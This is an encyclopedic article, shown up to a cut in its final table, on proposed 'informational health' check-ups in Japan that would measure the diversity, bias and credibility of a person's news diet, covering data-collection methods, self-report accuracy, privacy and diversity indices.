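# Informational health assessments: measuring the diversity, bias and credibility of a person's information diet

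## The proposal for an informational health check-up

An informational health assessment is a proposed voluntary check-up that measures a person's information diet and reports the results to them. The information diet is all the news and other information the person takes in over a period, from all channels, including newspapers, television, search engines, news apps and social media. Fujio Toriumi, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor of law at Keio University, proposed the idea in January 2022. They model it on the regular medical check-up, but instead of measures such as blood pressure, it would report how varied and credible the person's sources are, and how far a filter bubble or an echo chamber has narrowed what they see. As of late 2026, researchers and companies in Japan have built parts of such an assessment but not a complete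 one.

### Basic terms

Exposure is everything that appears in front of a person, and consumption is the part they open, read or watch. Someone who sees twenty headlines and opens one has been exposed to twenty items and consumed one.

Selective exposure is people's tendency to seek out views they already agree with, as when a voter follows only commentators from their own party. Toriumi (鳥海), in the 2022 slides *情報化社会と情報的健康*, describes it as the starting point of the echo chamber, a social setting in which a person meets mostly views like their own, such as a discussion group where every reply agrees with the original post. Members come to think that they are the majority and that no other opinion exists.

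A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a person sees, caused by an algorithm's personalised selection. For example, a news app might register a reader's taps on baseball stories and gradually stop showing foreign news. Filter bubbles and echo chambers have different causes, so their remedies differ too. A person can leave a filter bubble by turning personalisation off, but has to find other company to leave an echo chamber. A log of what appeared on the person's screen might look the same in both cases.

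Researchers disagree about how common either condition is. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined whether this is because studies define and measure the two terms differently. Toriumi and Yamamoto mostly write as if both conditions were well established, though in a footnote to their first text they call for careful empirical research and cite a Japanese book called *The internet does not divide society*.

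### Three versions of the proposal

The pandemic prompted that first text, *Toward a Wholesome Platform for Speech*, a joint statement subtitled "Digital Diet Declaration". In it, Toriumi and Yamamoto (2022) attributed the spread of false news to information diets that had become too large and too one-sided. They cited a 2021 survey in which the public relations firm Edelman graded people on four habits, such as engaging with opposing views and verifying a story before forwarding it. In Japan, 19% of people did well on at least three of the four, compared with an average of 26% across 27 countries.

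The proposed remedies included an "information checkup" at regular intervals. It would examine the diversity and credibility of a person's sources and present the results "as objective data". Software would also calculate how far a filter bubble or echo chamber had "infected" the person. Anyone unhappy with the result could go on a "digital diet", which meant turning down the personalisation on a platform or, in a serious case, consulting a specialist. The check-up would be voluntary, and the government would not run it.

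Version 2.0 followed in May 2023, in Japanese, with fourteen co-authors from universities, the law, news companies and advertising. In *健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて ver2.0*, 鳥海, 山本 (Yamamoto) and colleagues (2023) call the check-up an "information dock", a play on *ningen dokku*, the Japanese name for a thorough medical examination. They list four functions for it. Two repeat the 2022 plan, but with a more definite way to measure affliction, which is to show how far the information a person meets on social media diverges from the information on social media as a whole. The third is a simulation in which the user enters an extremely skewed environment, made up only of Covid conspiracy theories, video games or sweets, for example, and sees which videos, news and search results then arrive. The fourth is an avatar that would suffer on the user's behalf, because a bad information diet causes no pain. It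 would grow fat on sensational content and become bedridden if the diet stayed one-sided.

鳥海 and colleagues also note that people whose information diets are already very one-sided have little motive to come for a check-up, but leave open what incentive might bring them in.

The English-language account is shorter. Toriumi and Yamamoto (2024), in *Informational Health*, give the assessment four short paragraphs, in section 4.4, and drop the simulation and the avatar. What remains is:

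- the diversity of the sources a person consumes, "to see if there is any bias";
- the credibility of those sources;
- the extent to which filter bubbles or echo chambers have "afflicted" the person;
- the person's position in the information space, which a service would show by setting statistics on what they have encountered beside the way information reaches other users.

The phrase "objective data" refers to the diversity and credibility results. The weaker claim about affliction is that an assessment could make it "visible". Section 4.4 specifies what a person should learn, but the method still has to be worked out, including any formula, any threshold and where the records would come from.

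### The food analogy and the two companion measures

Toriumi and Yamamoto base their proposal for a check-up on an analogy with food. People in rich countries could eat whatever they like all day, yet many eat vegetables they do not enjoy for the sake of their health in twenty years' time. Toriumi and Yamamoto want people to show the same restraint with information, but they think the present market works against it. Platforms earn advertising money from attention, so they serve whatever holds it, and users get interesting material free. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. They credit people's ability to escape such short-term incentives in their diets to an understanding of what food does to them and an environment where they can control what they eat.

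Their measures try to reproduce those conditions. Literacy education supplies the understanding. Japanese children learn early that vegetables provide vitamins and meat provides protein, and the proposers want schools to teach the workings of the attention economy in the same way. They write that fewer than 20% of people know that recommendation systems filter and personalise what they see. (The 2023 text has a slightly different claim, that fewer than 20% recognise terms such as "filter bubble", and a person can know that a feed is personalised without knowing the term.)

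Content labels are the equivalent of the nutrition table on a food packet. A label might show who wrote an article, why they wrote it, and what ties they have to a company in the story. Existing checklists cover such details, but a reader who looked them up for every article would have time to read very few. Toriumi and Yamamoto therefore propose that platforms and media supply the labels, partly with the help of AI. They cite NewsGuard as an existing example, a browser extension that displays a rating of a news site's credibility and transparency.

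The assessment covers a person's whole information diet, whereas a lesson describes the information environment in general and a label describes a single item. The assessment can therefore reveal that a diet is one-sided even when every article in it is reputable and well labelled.

The analogy with nutrition is weakest where the assessment needs it most, in linking a diet to its effects on health. Nutritionists know what a lack of vitamin C does to a body, but Toriumi and Yamamoto concede that it is not yet clear which properties of information affect informational health, or how. 鳥海 and colleagues list identifying information's "nutrients" as an unsolved problem. Until that problem is solved, assessors can describe a person's information diet much more confidently than they can call it unhealthy.

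### What "healthy" means

The definition of informational health has changed, which affects what a score could mean. In 2022 it meant a certain immunity to fake news, acquired through a balanced information diet. Scoring everyone on the same scale fits that definition well enough, because if balance produces immunity, more balance is healthier for everyone.

Version 2.0 called this definition somewhat narrow. It redefined informational health as the state in which each person attains the health that they themselves aspire to, within an information environment that supports democracy. Immunity became only a part of it. The co-authors recalled that totalitarian movements, above all Nazi Germany's, had used the idea of health, and they hoped a more inclusive definition would lower the risk of such use. The 2024 paper similarly defines informational health as the state in which each individual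 achieves the "well-being" they aspire to, and adds that no outsider may impose it.

Toriumi (鳥海) acknowledged early on that informational health is hard to define. The 2022 slides considered both the absence of bias and the possession of correct information, but defined it as the ability to be in the state one wants to be in. In *健全な言論プラットフォームに向けて*, slides for a study group at Japan's communications ministry, Toriumi and Yamamoto (山本) again used food to illustrate this. One person wants to eat healthily and avoid illness, while another wants to keep eating delicious food and control gout with medicine. Both may count as healthy in their own terms.

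This is hard to reconcile with a common score, because a diversity figure is the same for both people and doesn't show which of them is content. The word "afflicted" adds to the problem by implying that an echo chamber is a disease, whatever the person wants from it. 遠山, 森田 and colleagues (2025), in *ローカルエコーチェンバーのステアリングに向けた認知研究*, argue that echo chambers can also help communities develop, and propose ways for people to steer them. Teppei Koguchi, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote version 2.0.

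An assessment could respect the definition by reporting figures and leaving each person to judge them against their own aims. But none of the four functions in version 2.0 involves asking the person about those aims, and its list of future work includes a system to measure a user's "degree" of informational health, which sounds like a single scale. The latest wording moves further in that direction by restoring balance to the definition. In *情報空間の現状と「情報的健康」*, slides for Tottori Prefecture from March 2026, 山本 defines informational health as a state in which people take in varied information in a balanced way, or attend to its authenticity and safety, and so gain immunity and can pursue the happiness they each seek.

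### The stages of an assessment

Whatever the definition, an assessment has to pass through five stages. Take an invented reader who opened 100 news items last month.

1. **Record.** Somebody has to log the diet, for instance from an app's history or a diary. Here the log holds the 100 items opened, which is consumption. The thousands of headlines the reader scrolled past are missing.
2. **Classify.** Each item gets labels, such as its outlet, its topic, its slant (political lean) or the credibility rating of its source. Suppose that 70 of the 100 items came through one news portal.
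3. **Score.** A formula turns the labels into a number. The simplest is the share of the largest source, here 70%.
4. **Compare.** The number means little until it stands beside a reference diet, such as the average user's or an unpersonalised feed. If the average user's largest source has a 40% share, this reader's diet is unusually concentrated.
5. **Report.** The reader sees the result, as a plain figure or with a verdict attached.

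An early choice about how to classify items can reverse the result. If the portal carries stories from thirty newspapers and the analyst classifies them by newspaper, the same reader may turn out to have a very varied diet.

### What exists in Japan

In their slides for the ministry, Toriumi and Yamamoto gave two very different examples of an information dock. One is an echo-chamber visualiser for Twitter that Toriumi's laboratory put online. It compares how the posts on a user's timeline are distributed among Twitter's communities with how all posts on Twitter are distributed, and treats the difference as the user's bias. If one community supplied 60% of a timeline but 15% of all posts, that gap would count towards the bias. The tool uses behavioural records, so the user answers no questions. It measures exposure on Twitter only and does not rate credibility.

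The other example, the Yahoo! News check-up, consisted only of a nine-question quiz on reading, checking and sharing news, which the Japanese news service ran from 28 February to 19 May 2022 (Yahoo!ニュース, 2022). By 25 April, 107,274 people had taken part, and they got about 81% of the answers right. They did best, at 94%, on a question about what to do after sharing something that turns out to be false. People in their twenties averaged 88%. The scores measure knowledge of the right answers among people who chose to take a quiz about news, and someone who reads only a single partisan website could get full marks. Kazuhiro Taira, the media scholar who supervised the questions, later co-wrote version 2.0.

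*Visualization of Information Acquisition Status of Individuals using News Viewing Logs* (Mouri, Yamamura and Fujii, 2025) describes a more recent prototype from the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. The researchers first surveyed 1,299 people online, aged 15 to 69, who regularly follow the news. In the survey, 60.6% said they wanted to follow the main news in a balanced way, while 25.2% preferred to concentrate on fields that interested them. About half thought their own news diet was skewed, and about one in ten thought it was not. The researchers note that these perceptions may not match what people really read.

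Mouri and colleagues' system measures behaviour, using a personal data store that collects a user's viewing records from several services. A language model converts the title and summary of each news item into a long list of numbers that represents its content. An algorithm called UMAP then reduces each list to two dimensions and plots the item as a dot, with similar stories close together. The plot shows the user's items against all the news in circulation. A wide scatter suggests broad reading, while a tight cluster suggests a fixation on one subject. They confirmed that the plot works but left the validity of the display for later study. This gap matters because UMAP keeps neighbours together better than it preserves long distances, so the width of a scatter is a rough guide to breadth. The plot also shows only topics, so a person who read about forty subjects in one unreliable outlet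 would appear to read broadly.

A much smaller tool came out of a training programme at NICT (2023), Japan's national institute for information and communications technology. It calculates the spread of a person's web searches once enough have accumulated, so it too measures behaviour. Its maker said that whether more spread is better depends on how many interests a person has.

Public bodies have adopted the proposal's vocabulary more than its measurements. Two study groups at the communications ministry have discussed informational health, and the ministry's 2023 white paper covers it. In a June 2025 meeting paper, Tottori Prefecture uses the food analogy for literacy teaching, warning against "unbalanced eating" and "overeating" of information, but the teaching doesn't involve recording what anyone reads. Yamamoto's 2026 slides list several bodies now active on the subject, including Tottori,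 the NHK Foundation and a Keio research centre, but describe no working assessment.

*健全な言論プラットフォームに向けてver2.0*, another set of slides by Toriumi and Yamamoto for the ministry, lists the measuring system under future work and names digital platforms, which hold the records, as its likely implementers. To persuade platforms that variety is good for business, Toriumi and Yamamoto analysed data from the Japanese news app Gunosy for 2019 and 2021. They used propensity score matching, which pairs users who are alike on measured characteristics, and found in both years that users who viewed diverse articles were more likely to keep using the app than those who viewed homogeneous ones. However, matching cannot remove unmeasured differences, and people who enjoy news more may both read more widely and keep using the app longer.

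## Recording what a person reads, watches and is shown

Digital platforms hold the most detailed records of what people read and watch, but each platform records only its own part of a person's information diet. In one day a person might hear the headlines on the radio, scroll past thirty more on a phone, read two articles on an office computer and argue about one of them over dinner. Assessors can choose from five main methods, but no existing method captures all of that.

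| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire or diary | A person's memory | Outlets used, days per week | Whatever the person forgets or misjudges |
| Browser extension or history file | Addresses of visited pages | A dated list of visits | Most phone apps, television, print, unopened headlines |
| Data donation | The file a platform exports at the user's request | The history of one account | Other services, offline news, anything the platform leaves out of the file |
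| A platform's own logs | Events on the platform | Recommendations and clicks, sometimes viewing time | Everything outside the platform |
| Screen capture | Images of the screen at short intervals | The text and pictures on display, in any app | Other screens, print, radio |

Television and conversation are especially serious gaps. A log of phone and computer use leaves out whatever people watch on a television set. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) cites an estimate that news makes up 14% of the average American's total media diet, with television still a dominant source. Only a questionnaire or diary can cover conversation. This is a problem for an assessment meant to detect echo chambers, because an echo chamber consists largely of the people someone talks to.

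### What people report about themselves

Questionnaires can cover every channel at once without access to anyone's devices, but people estimate their own media use badly.

Prior (2009), in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, measured the error in self-reports of watching American television news. In a large election survey in 2000, interviewers asked people on how many of the past seven days they had watched the national network news. Prior divided each answer by seven to get the person's chance of watching on a given day, averaged those chances and scaled the result up to the voting-age population. For most of the year this implied a nightly audience of 85 to 110 million. The ratings company Nielsen, which had meters on the television sets of about 5,000 households, put the audience at 30 to 35 million.

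Exaggeration varies with age, so an assessor can't correct for it by dividing every answer by three. People aged 18 to 34 reported more than eight times the viewing that Nielsen measured for their age group, while people aged 55 and over reported about twice what Nielsen measured for theirs. Prior concluded that the average respondent over 55 who reports three days has most likely watched more newscasts than the average respondent under 35 who reports five. Dividing by each group's factor gives roughly 1.5 newscasts for the older person and 0.6 for the younger one. This correction works only for averages, because nobody knows how much a particular person exaggerates.

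Newer studies have compared self-reports with automatic logs of phone and social media use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 66 such comparisons and found a correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. Differences in reported use therefore account for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the differences in logged use. The group's average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in just three of 49 comparisons; it was too high in 23 and too low in 23. Individual errors can be much larger, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average.

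*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) found somewhat better results when it checked TikTok users' answers against their donated records. About 60% of users had logged times within the range they reported, with a tolerance of 25%, and nearly all the others had over-reported.

Those studies concern how long or how often people use a device or service. An assessment also has to record which news outlets they use, and the evidence on that is more confusing. Pew Research Center's *The promise and pitfalls of using passive data* (2020) compared survey answers from a national sample of Americans with tracking data from the same people's devices. In the survey, 45% said they had used news sites or apps on at least five of the past seven days, but the trackers showed only about 20% doing so. For the *New York Times*, 28% reported using it in the past week,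 while the trackers showed 8%.

In the survey, 31% of people said they had visited Fox News online in the past week, while the trackers found only 13% visiting over a whole month. The difference resembles Prior's result, but the traffic company Comscore put the monthly figure at 41% of online Americans, so the trackers had evidently missed a lot. Only 28% of the participants said that all their devices were being tracked. Pew Research Center concluded that both methods were flawed, but that the trackers' gaps were the bigger problem for measuring a complete news diet.

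In *The Blind Spots of Measuring Online News Exposure*, González-Bailón and Xenos also found that surveys can underestimate exposure. They compared Comscore data for 2014 to 2018 with annual surveys in nine countries, in which respondents picked the outlets they used from a list of about 30. Once the Comscore data included mobile phones, the surveys underestimated the online audience of most outlets, the opposite of the pattern for television. Such lists also leave out the many small outlets where niche reading takes place. The study compared whole audiences, so it can't show how wrong any one respondent was.

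Researchers disagree about why people misreport how much news they follow. In *Improving media effects research through better measurement* (2009), Prior used experiments within two surveys and traced the exaggeration to poor recall and faulty inference. People who find politics interesting may assume that they watch more news than they can remember. Social desirability, the wish to look good, did not explain the results. Pew Research Center, however, found more over-reporting among people who considered following the news very important to being a good citizen, and attributed it to social desirability. I think these results conflict less than they seem to, since people who value the news may also infer that they must follow it often.

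The latest comparison is more encouraging about mainstream news. *Testing the Reliability of Survey and Tracking Data on News Consumption* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September conference talk by Milin Zhang, whose project surveyed nearly 700 German residents and collected their web browsing data. Survey answers and browsing data correlated strongly for mainstream political information but much more weakly for alternative media. Self-reports may therefore be least reliable for alternative media, which include some of the outlets of most interest to an assessor.

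### A score built on self-reports

Edelman used answers of this kind to grade people in its 2021 survey of "information hygiene", which Toriumi and Yamamoto cited in their first joint statement. It rated people "good" if they did well on at least three of four habits and "poor" if they did well on one or none. In Japan, 19% were good and 56% were poor, compared with 26% and 39% on average.

Edelman asked people about their own habits, some of which are hard to judge in oneself. Someone who hears only one side may sincerely believe that they engage with differing views, because they don't know how much they are missing. Comparing countries also requires assuming that people everywhere describe themselves equally favorably. If Japanese respondents were more modest, Japan would score lower even with identical habits. Prior found large differences in exaggeration between age groups within one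 country, so it would be risky to assume that the 27 countries don't differ.

### Browser extensions and other trackers

Trackers avoid the problem of memory, but what they record depends on where they sit. Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, considered three designs:

- A proxy is a server that all of a person's web traffic passes through. It can cover several devices, including phones, but it is expensive to run, and many employers block it on work computers.
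- A history reader is a program that the user runs once to analyse the browser's stored history. It needs a different version for each operating system and can fail on unusual set-ups.
- A browser extension runs on any operating system and needs fewer permissions, which may make people more willing to install it. It can't see into phone apps or other programs.

They chose an extension, Balancer, which collected only visits to listed news sites.

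A tracker on a phone can miss what a person reads inside apps. The software in the Pew Research Center study could detect that someone had opened the *New York Times* app, but not which stories they read there. If the person tapped a *Times* link inside the Facebook app, the software recorded only Facebook. It also missed news alerts unless the person tapped them.

A list of web addresses is also an imperfect record of what a person read. To classify an article, an assessor may have to fetch the page later, and it may have changed or may look different to another visitor. *Beyond time delays* tested this with 412 German participants, whose browsers saved 34,108 news article visits as they happened. When the researchers fetched the same addresses separately, about a third of the content differed even with almost no delay. Waiting 90 days added only about 6.5 percentage points. An assessor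 can avoid most of this error by saving the page as the reader saw it, but that means collecting much more personal material.

Researchers used to treat tracking data as the standard for judging surveys. *Two Half-Truths Make a Whole* (2019) pointed out that few studies had examined the biases of tracking itself. In *Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys*, Cernat et al. (2024) still considered it far from clear that digital traces are always of higher quality than survey answers. For an individual check-up, the danger is an incomplete log that looks precise. A person who reads one newspaper on a tracked laptop and five others on an untracked phone would appear to have a very narrow diet.

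### Data donation

In data donation, people give researchers the records a platform holds on them. The practice rests largely on two rights in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The right of access lets people get a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The right to data portability lets them receive the data they have provided in a machine-readable format and pass it on to someone else. In response, platforms have built tools that let users download a file of their past activity. In Japan, an assessment would depend on Japanese law and on the downloads that platforms offer there.

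The main advantage for an assessment is that the record already exists. A person can sign up today and donate last year's viewing history, so knowing about the assessment cannot have changed what they watched. The file may also contain searches, reactions and private messages that outsiders could not otherwise obtain. Some exports seem very complete. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* compared TikTok's files with the researchers' own use of the app and found every video interaction in them.

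Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* that platforms design their data export files to satisfy access requests, not for use as research instruments. Names, level of detail and completeness differ between services and change over time. For example, two platforms may both export a field called "viewed", but one may count a post that was on screen for a moment while the other counts only videos the user played. A person's score could also change because a company reorganised its files.

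Many people also give up before finishing. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those, or roughly 27% of the whole group, succeeded. People who want a check-up might be more persistent than survey participants, but they would have to repeat the procedure for every platform they use.

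### Why exposure is harder to record than consumption

Software can easily log when a person opens an article, but not when they see a headline. A platform may be able to record that it sent the headline to a phone, and perhaps that the headline was on the screen, but not whether the person looked at it. Some people get much of their news from headlines. In an early trial, Munson and colleagues tracked clicks from the link-sharing sites Digg and Reddit to news stories. The median user clicked through less than once every two days, and the researchers suspected that skimming the summaries was enough for many users.

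A platform's own logs also have gaps as a record of what a person was shown. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, analysed six months of records from a mobile news app, covering 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The app logged a personalised list of recommendations for each user and day, but did not confirm that the items had appeared on screen. Where a list was available, only about 11% of the articles that users clicked were on that day's list. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, and headline sections alone accounted for 65%. An assessor who treated the recommendation log as a full record of what a user was shown would miss most of the ways that user found news.

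Recording what a person clicks instead of what they are shown can change the result. In Park's data, the largest news category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks, so the app looks much less varied when measured by clicks. Part of this gap arises because people click on fewer items than they are shown. Someone who sees 200 recommendations and clicks five can't click on more than five categories, however broad their interests. To correct for this, Park randomly sampled as many of each user's recommendations as the user had clicks. Among 251 users with enough data, the largest category's share was still about seven percentage points higher in the clicks than in the samples, a much smaller gap than in the raw figures.

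Screen capture comes closest to recording exposure directly, because it preserves whatever was on display in any app, including headlines the person never opened. González-Bailón and Xenos call it a rich source of data but note that methods based on special apps take considerable resources, which is one reason many researchers stay with questionnaires. Screen capture is also the most intrusive of the five methods, since the images include messages, bank balances and other people's photographs. It also doesn't record which parts of the screen the person looked at.

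### Clicks, page views and minutes

Consumption is easier to log, but the result still depends on the unit of measurement. For example, a hypothetical reader's phone shows 100 headlines one evening, 40 about sport and 60 about politics. The reader opens eight short sports reports, spending a minute on each, then reads two political articles for 16 minutes each. The political site splits each article across four pages.

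| Unit | Sport | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines shown | 40% | 60% |
| Articles clicked | 80% | 20% |
| Page views | 50% | 50% |
| Minutes | 20% | 80% |

All four rows are accurate. Clicks show what attracted the reader, and page views depend partly on how a site lays out its articles. Minutes are the closest measure of attention, but a timer keeps running when the reader steps away, and Parry and colleagues warn that some tracking tools count background activity as active use. Television has the same ambiguity. Prior explains that Nielsen calculates both a total audience, which includes everyone who watched any part of a programme, and an average audience, which weights viewers by how much of it they watched.

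An assessment therefore has to state its unit. It would be correct to tell this reader that "80% of the articles you opened were about sport", but "80% of your news is about sport" would be misleading.

### News through chatbots and search summaries

AI chatbots and search summaries make it harder to say what counts as a source. Few people in the US used them for news when EMARKETER, a market research firm, reported figures in an undated briefing. In the previous week, 4% of people had used ChatGPT for news, 2% had used Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, and 1% had used Perplexity. The figures probably predate 2026, and use may well have grown since. They are also self-reported, and a person who searches for a politician's name and reads the summary at the top of the page may not think of that as getting news from AI.

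Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the day's news on ten mornings. Each answer cites three outlets, and the person never opens a link. A browser extension that looks for visits to news sites would record no news. An assessor could count the chatbot as the only source, or count the cited outlets and find up to thirty.

How to count the sources behind a chatbot's news answer depends on what the assessor wants to know. The chatbot is the relevant source if the question is who selected and worded the news, and the outlets it cites are relevant if the question is whose reporting the answer uses. A news portal raises a similar problem, but it usually passes on an article intact. A chatbot rewrites its material and may lose an outlet's emphasis, caveats and accuracy, so a good credibility rating for the outlet does not guarantee a reliable answer. Citations also don't show how much each outlet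 contributed, and when an answer cites three outlets, one may have supplied nearly all of the material.

A sensible record would list the chatbot and the outlets it cited in separate columns, along with the text of the answer. An assessor can't reconstruct that text later, because asking the same question again may produce a different answer.

### Privacy and processing on the user's own device

The better the record, the more it reveals about a person. A year of reading can suggest how someone votes, what illnesses they worry about and whether they are looking for another job. Toriumi and Yamamoto warn that profiling can predict people's political convictions with an "extremely high level of accuracy", and that others can use such profiles to manipulate them. They offer little evidence that it is that accurate, and some inferences will be wrong. A journalist, for example, may read a party's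 website every day without supporting the party. But wrong inferences can also harm people. The assessment that Toriumi and Yamamoto propose would have to compile much the same kind of profile, so it matters who holds it. In the news app that Park studied, only authorised platform staff could open the raw logs.

One safeguard is to process the record on the user's own device. The user downloads the file from the platform and opens it in a tool that runs in the browser. The tool extracts the required fields, such as the outlet and date of each article, and discards the rest. The user can then review what remains before deciding whether to send it. Zhao and colleagues describe several research tools like this, including Port and the Data Donation Module. Another, Dona, keeps the times and lengths of chat messages, but the text never leaves the browser.

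How much a tool can discard depends on what the assessment measures. Counting outlets requires only their names, but judging the slant of an article or the range of views in a discussion requires the text. Zhao and colleagues point out that removing content may remove what a study is about. Their system, CANDOR, stores richer material under protection and lets participants choose which platforms, types of data and periods to share. That control is good for privacy, but a person who leaves out an embarrassing month or app will get a result that doesn't reflect their actual diet.

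For a private check-up, the text can stay on the device if the classifying software can run there. The device could also download the average user's figures and make the comparison locally, so that nobody else sees the result. But that average has to be based on data from people who agree to share their reading, and they may differ from those who don't.

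## Measuring the diversity of sources

Suppose an assessor has a list of the 100 articles that one reader opened last month. They came from four outlets: 40 from A, 30 from B, 20 from C and 10 from D. The assessor should tell the reader how diverse their information diet is, but several standard formulas for diversity give different answers. The answer also depends on whether the assessor counts outlets or something else, such as owners or topics.

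### Variety, balance and disparity

Ecologists worked on this problem long before news researchers did, because they needed to compare the mix of species in different forests. Researchers in many fields now divide diversity into three parts, which van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, defines roughly as follows:

- **Variety** is the number of categories. The reader has four outlets.
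- **Balance** is how evenly the items are spread over the categories. A split of 25 each would be perfectly balanced, and a split of 97, 1, 1 and 1 would be very unbalanced.
- **Disparity** is how much the categories differ from each other. Four tabloids from one city are less disparate than a tabloid, a business daily, a public broadcaster and a foreign magazine.

Diversity rises if variety, balance or disparity (how different the sources are from one another) rises while the other two stay the same. *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) credits this three-part scheme to Andy Stirling, a specialist in science policy, who held that each part is necessary for diversity but not sufficient. Source diversity usually covers only variety and balance, so two readers can have the same score even if one reads four near-copies of the same paper.

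### From an index to an effective number

In the formulas below, pᵢ is the share of the diet that comes from outlet i, so the reader's shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Measure | Formula | Reader's value | Effective number of outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | S | 4 | 4 |
| Shannon entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 1.28 | e^H = 3.6 |
| Simpson or Herfindahl index | Σ pᵢ² | 0.30 | 1 ÷ 0.30 = 3.3 |
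| Gini-Simpson index | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0.70 | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 3.3 |

The plain count measures variety alone. It would still be 4 if 97 of the articles came from A.

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess which outlet a randomly chosen article came from. Each outlet contributes its share multiplied by the logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. For this reader, the total is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 with natural logarithms but 1.85 with logarithms to base 2, so an entropy figure can't be interpreted unless the assessor states the base.

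The Simpson index is the chance that two articles, each drawn at random from the full list, come from the same outlet. Economists call the same measure the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. The index falls as diversity rises, so many researchers subtract it from 1 to get the Gini-Simpson index.

The last column puts all of these on one scale, the effective number, which is the number of equally used outlets that would produce the same index value. For entropy, D outlets with a share of 1/D each have an entropy of ln D, and setting ln D to 1.28 gives D = 3.6. This reader's diet is about as diverse as one spread evenly over three or four outlets.

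The ecologist Lou Jost argued for this conversion to effective numbers in *Entropy and diversity* (2006). He pointed out that most people would call a community of sixteen equally common species twice as diverse as one of eight, but their entropies are 4 and 3 in base 2. The Gini-Simpson index is worse in this respect. If someone cut their reading from 100 equally used outlets to 50, their score would fall only from 0.99 to 0.98, while the effective number would fall from 100 to 50.

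A single formula produces all the effective numbers in the table:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The parameter q sets how much weight rarely used outlets get. At q = 0 the formula gives the plain count, at q = 2 it gives the Simpson version, and as q approaches 1 it approaches the entropy version. If the ten articles from D are replaced with one article from each of ten new outlets, the plain count rises from 4 to 13, the entropy version from 3.6 to 4.5, and the Simpson version only from 3.3 to 3.4.

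The choice of q can reverse a comparison between two people. Suppose a second reader opens 60 articles from one outlet and two from each of twenty others. The entropy version (q = 1) gives this person 6.5 effective outlets, far more than the first reader's 3.6. The Simpson version (q = 2) gives them 2.7, fewer than the first reader's 3.3. The entropy figure reflects the many outlets the second reader occasionally opens, while the Simpson figure reflects their dependence on a favourite. Jost prefers q = 1 because it weights each category exactly by its frequency, but an assessor worried about dependence on one outlet has a good reason to choose q = 2. Jost also calls effective numbers "true" diversities, but Hoffmann and Hoffmann (2008) replied in *Is there a "true" diversity?* that they are not what the name suggests.

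Balance can also be measured separately. *Measuring Variety, Balance, and Disparity* (2023), a study of media coverage of Germany's 2021 federal election, uses Shannon's evenness index, which divides the entropy by the highest entropy possible for that number of categories to give a score from 0 to 1. The study's example of low balance, a list of ten headlines with eight on one topic and two on another, scores 0.72, which a layperson might think is decent. The four-outlet reader scores 0.92, and someone who splits their reading equally between two outlets scores a perfect 1. An evenness score is therefore misleading unless it is reported with the number of categories.

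### Adding the distance between sources

None of these formulas takes any account of disparity. The usual remedy is Rao-Stirling diversity:

Δ = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of outlets, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between outlets i and j, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The result is the average distance between the outlets of two articles drawn at random.

If every outlet is completely different from every other, the reader scores 0.70, the same as on the Gini-Simpson index. Now suppose that A and B are very alike, with a distance of 0.2. That pair then contributes 0.048 instead of 0.24, and the total drops to 0.51. Converted in the same way as the Gini-Simpson index, this is about 2.0 effective outlets. If the distance between A and B were zero, the result would be exactly what an assessor would get by counting them as a single outlet: 0.46, or 1.9 effective outlets.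 (Some researchers, including van Dam, count each pair once and not in both orders, which halves every Rao-Stirling score.)

The Rao-Stirling score depends on how the distances between outlets are measured. An assessor could base these on the outlets' topics, wording, audiences or political lean, and each basis would produce a different score. Van Dam calls the choice of similarity measure ad hoc, and also objects that pairwise distances can miss differences in diversity. The second objection can be restated for news with three outlets that cover three topics each. If all three cover politics and each adds two topics of its own, they cover seven topics in total. If instead each pair shares a different topic, they cover only six. Any two outlets have one topic in common out of five in both cases, so the pairwise distances and the Rao-Stirling score are the same. Van Dam's alternative measures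 overlap across the whole set, and gives 2.08 effective categories in the first case and 1.89 in the second.

*Diversity and Interdisciplinarity* (2018) argues that Rao-Stirling diversity cannot separate three properties because it multiplies only two factors, one for the sources' shares and one for the distances between them. If a person's score fell from 0.51 to 0.40 over a year, they might have dropped an outlet, come to rely more on a favourite, or switched to outlets that resemble each other. Each case would call for different advice, so the assessor would need to report the parts as well as the total.

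An assessor can also measure diversity without using categories. *The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes an effective number based only on how similar the items are. The assessor fills a table with the similarity of every pair of articles, divides it by the number of articles, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise its structure). A hundred copies of one article score 1, a hundred completely unrelated articles score 100, and two articles with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. A measure like this could quantify the breadth shown in the NHK prototype's scatter plots, which the user has to judge by eye. But the score depends on the software that measures similarity, and a reader would find it hard to check.

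### What to count

So far the categories have been outlets. The table below classifies the same 100 articles in other ways and gives the entropy version of the effective number for each. Outlets A and B belong to one company, and D is a foreign newspaper.

| Category | Split | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 4.7 |
| Outlet | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3.6 |
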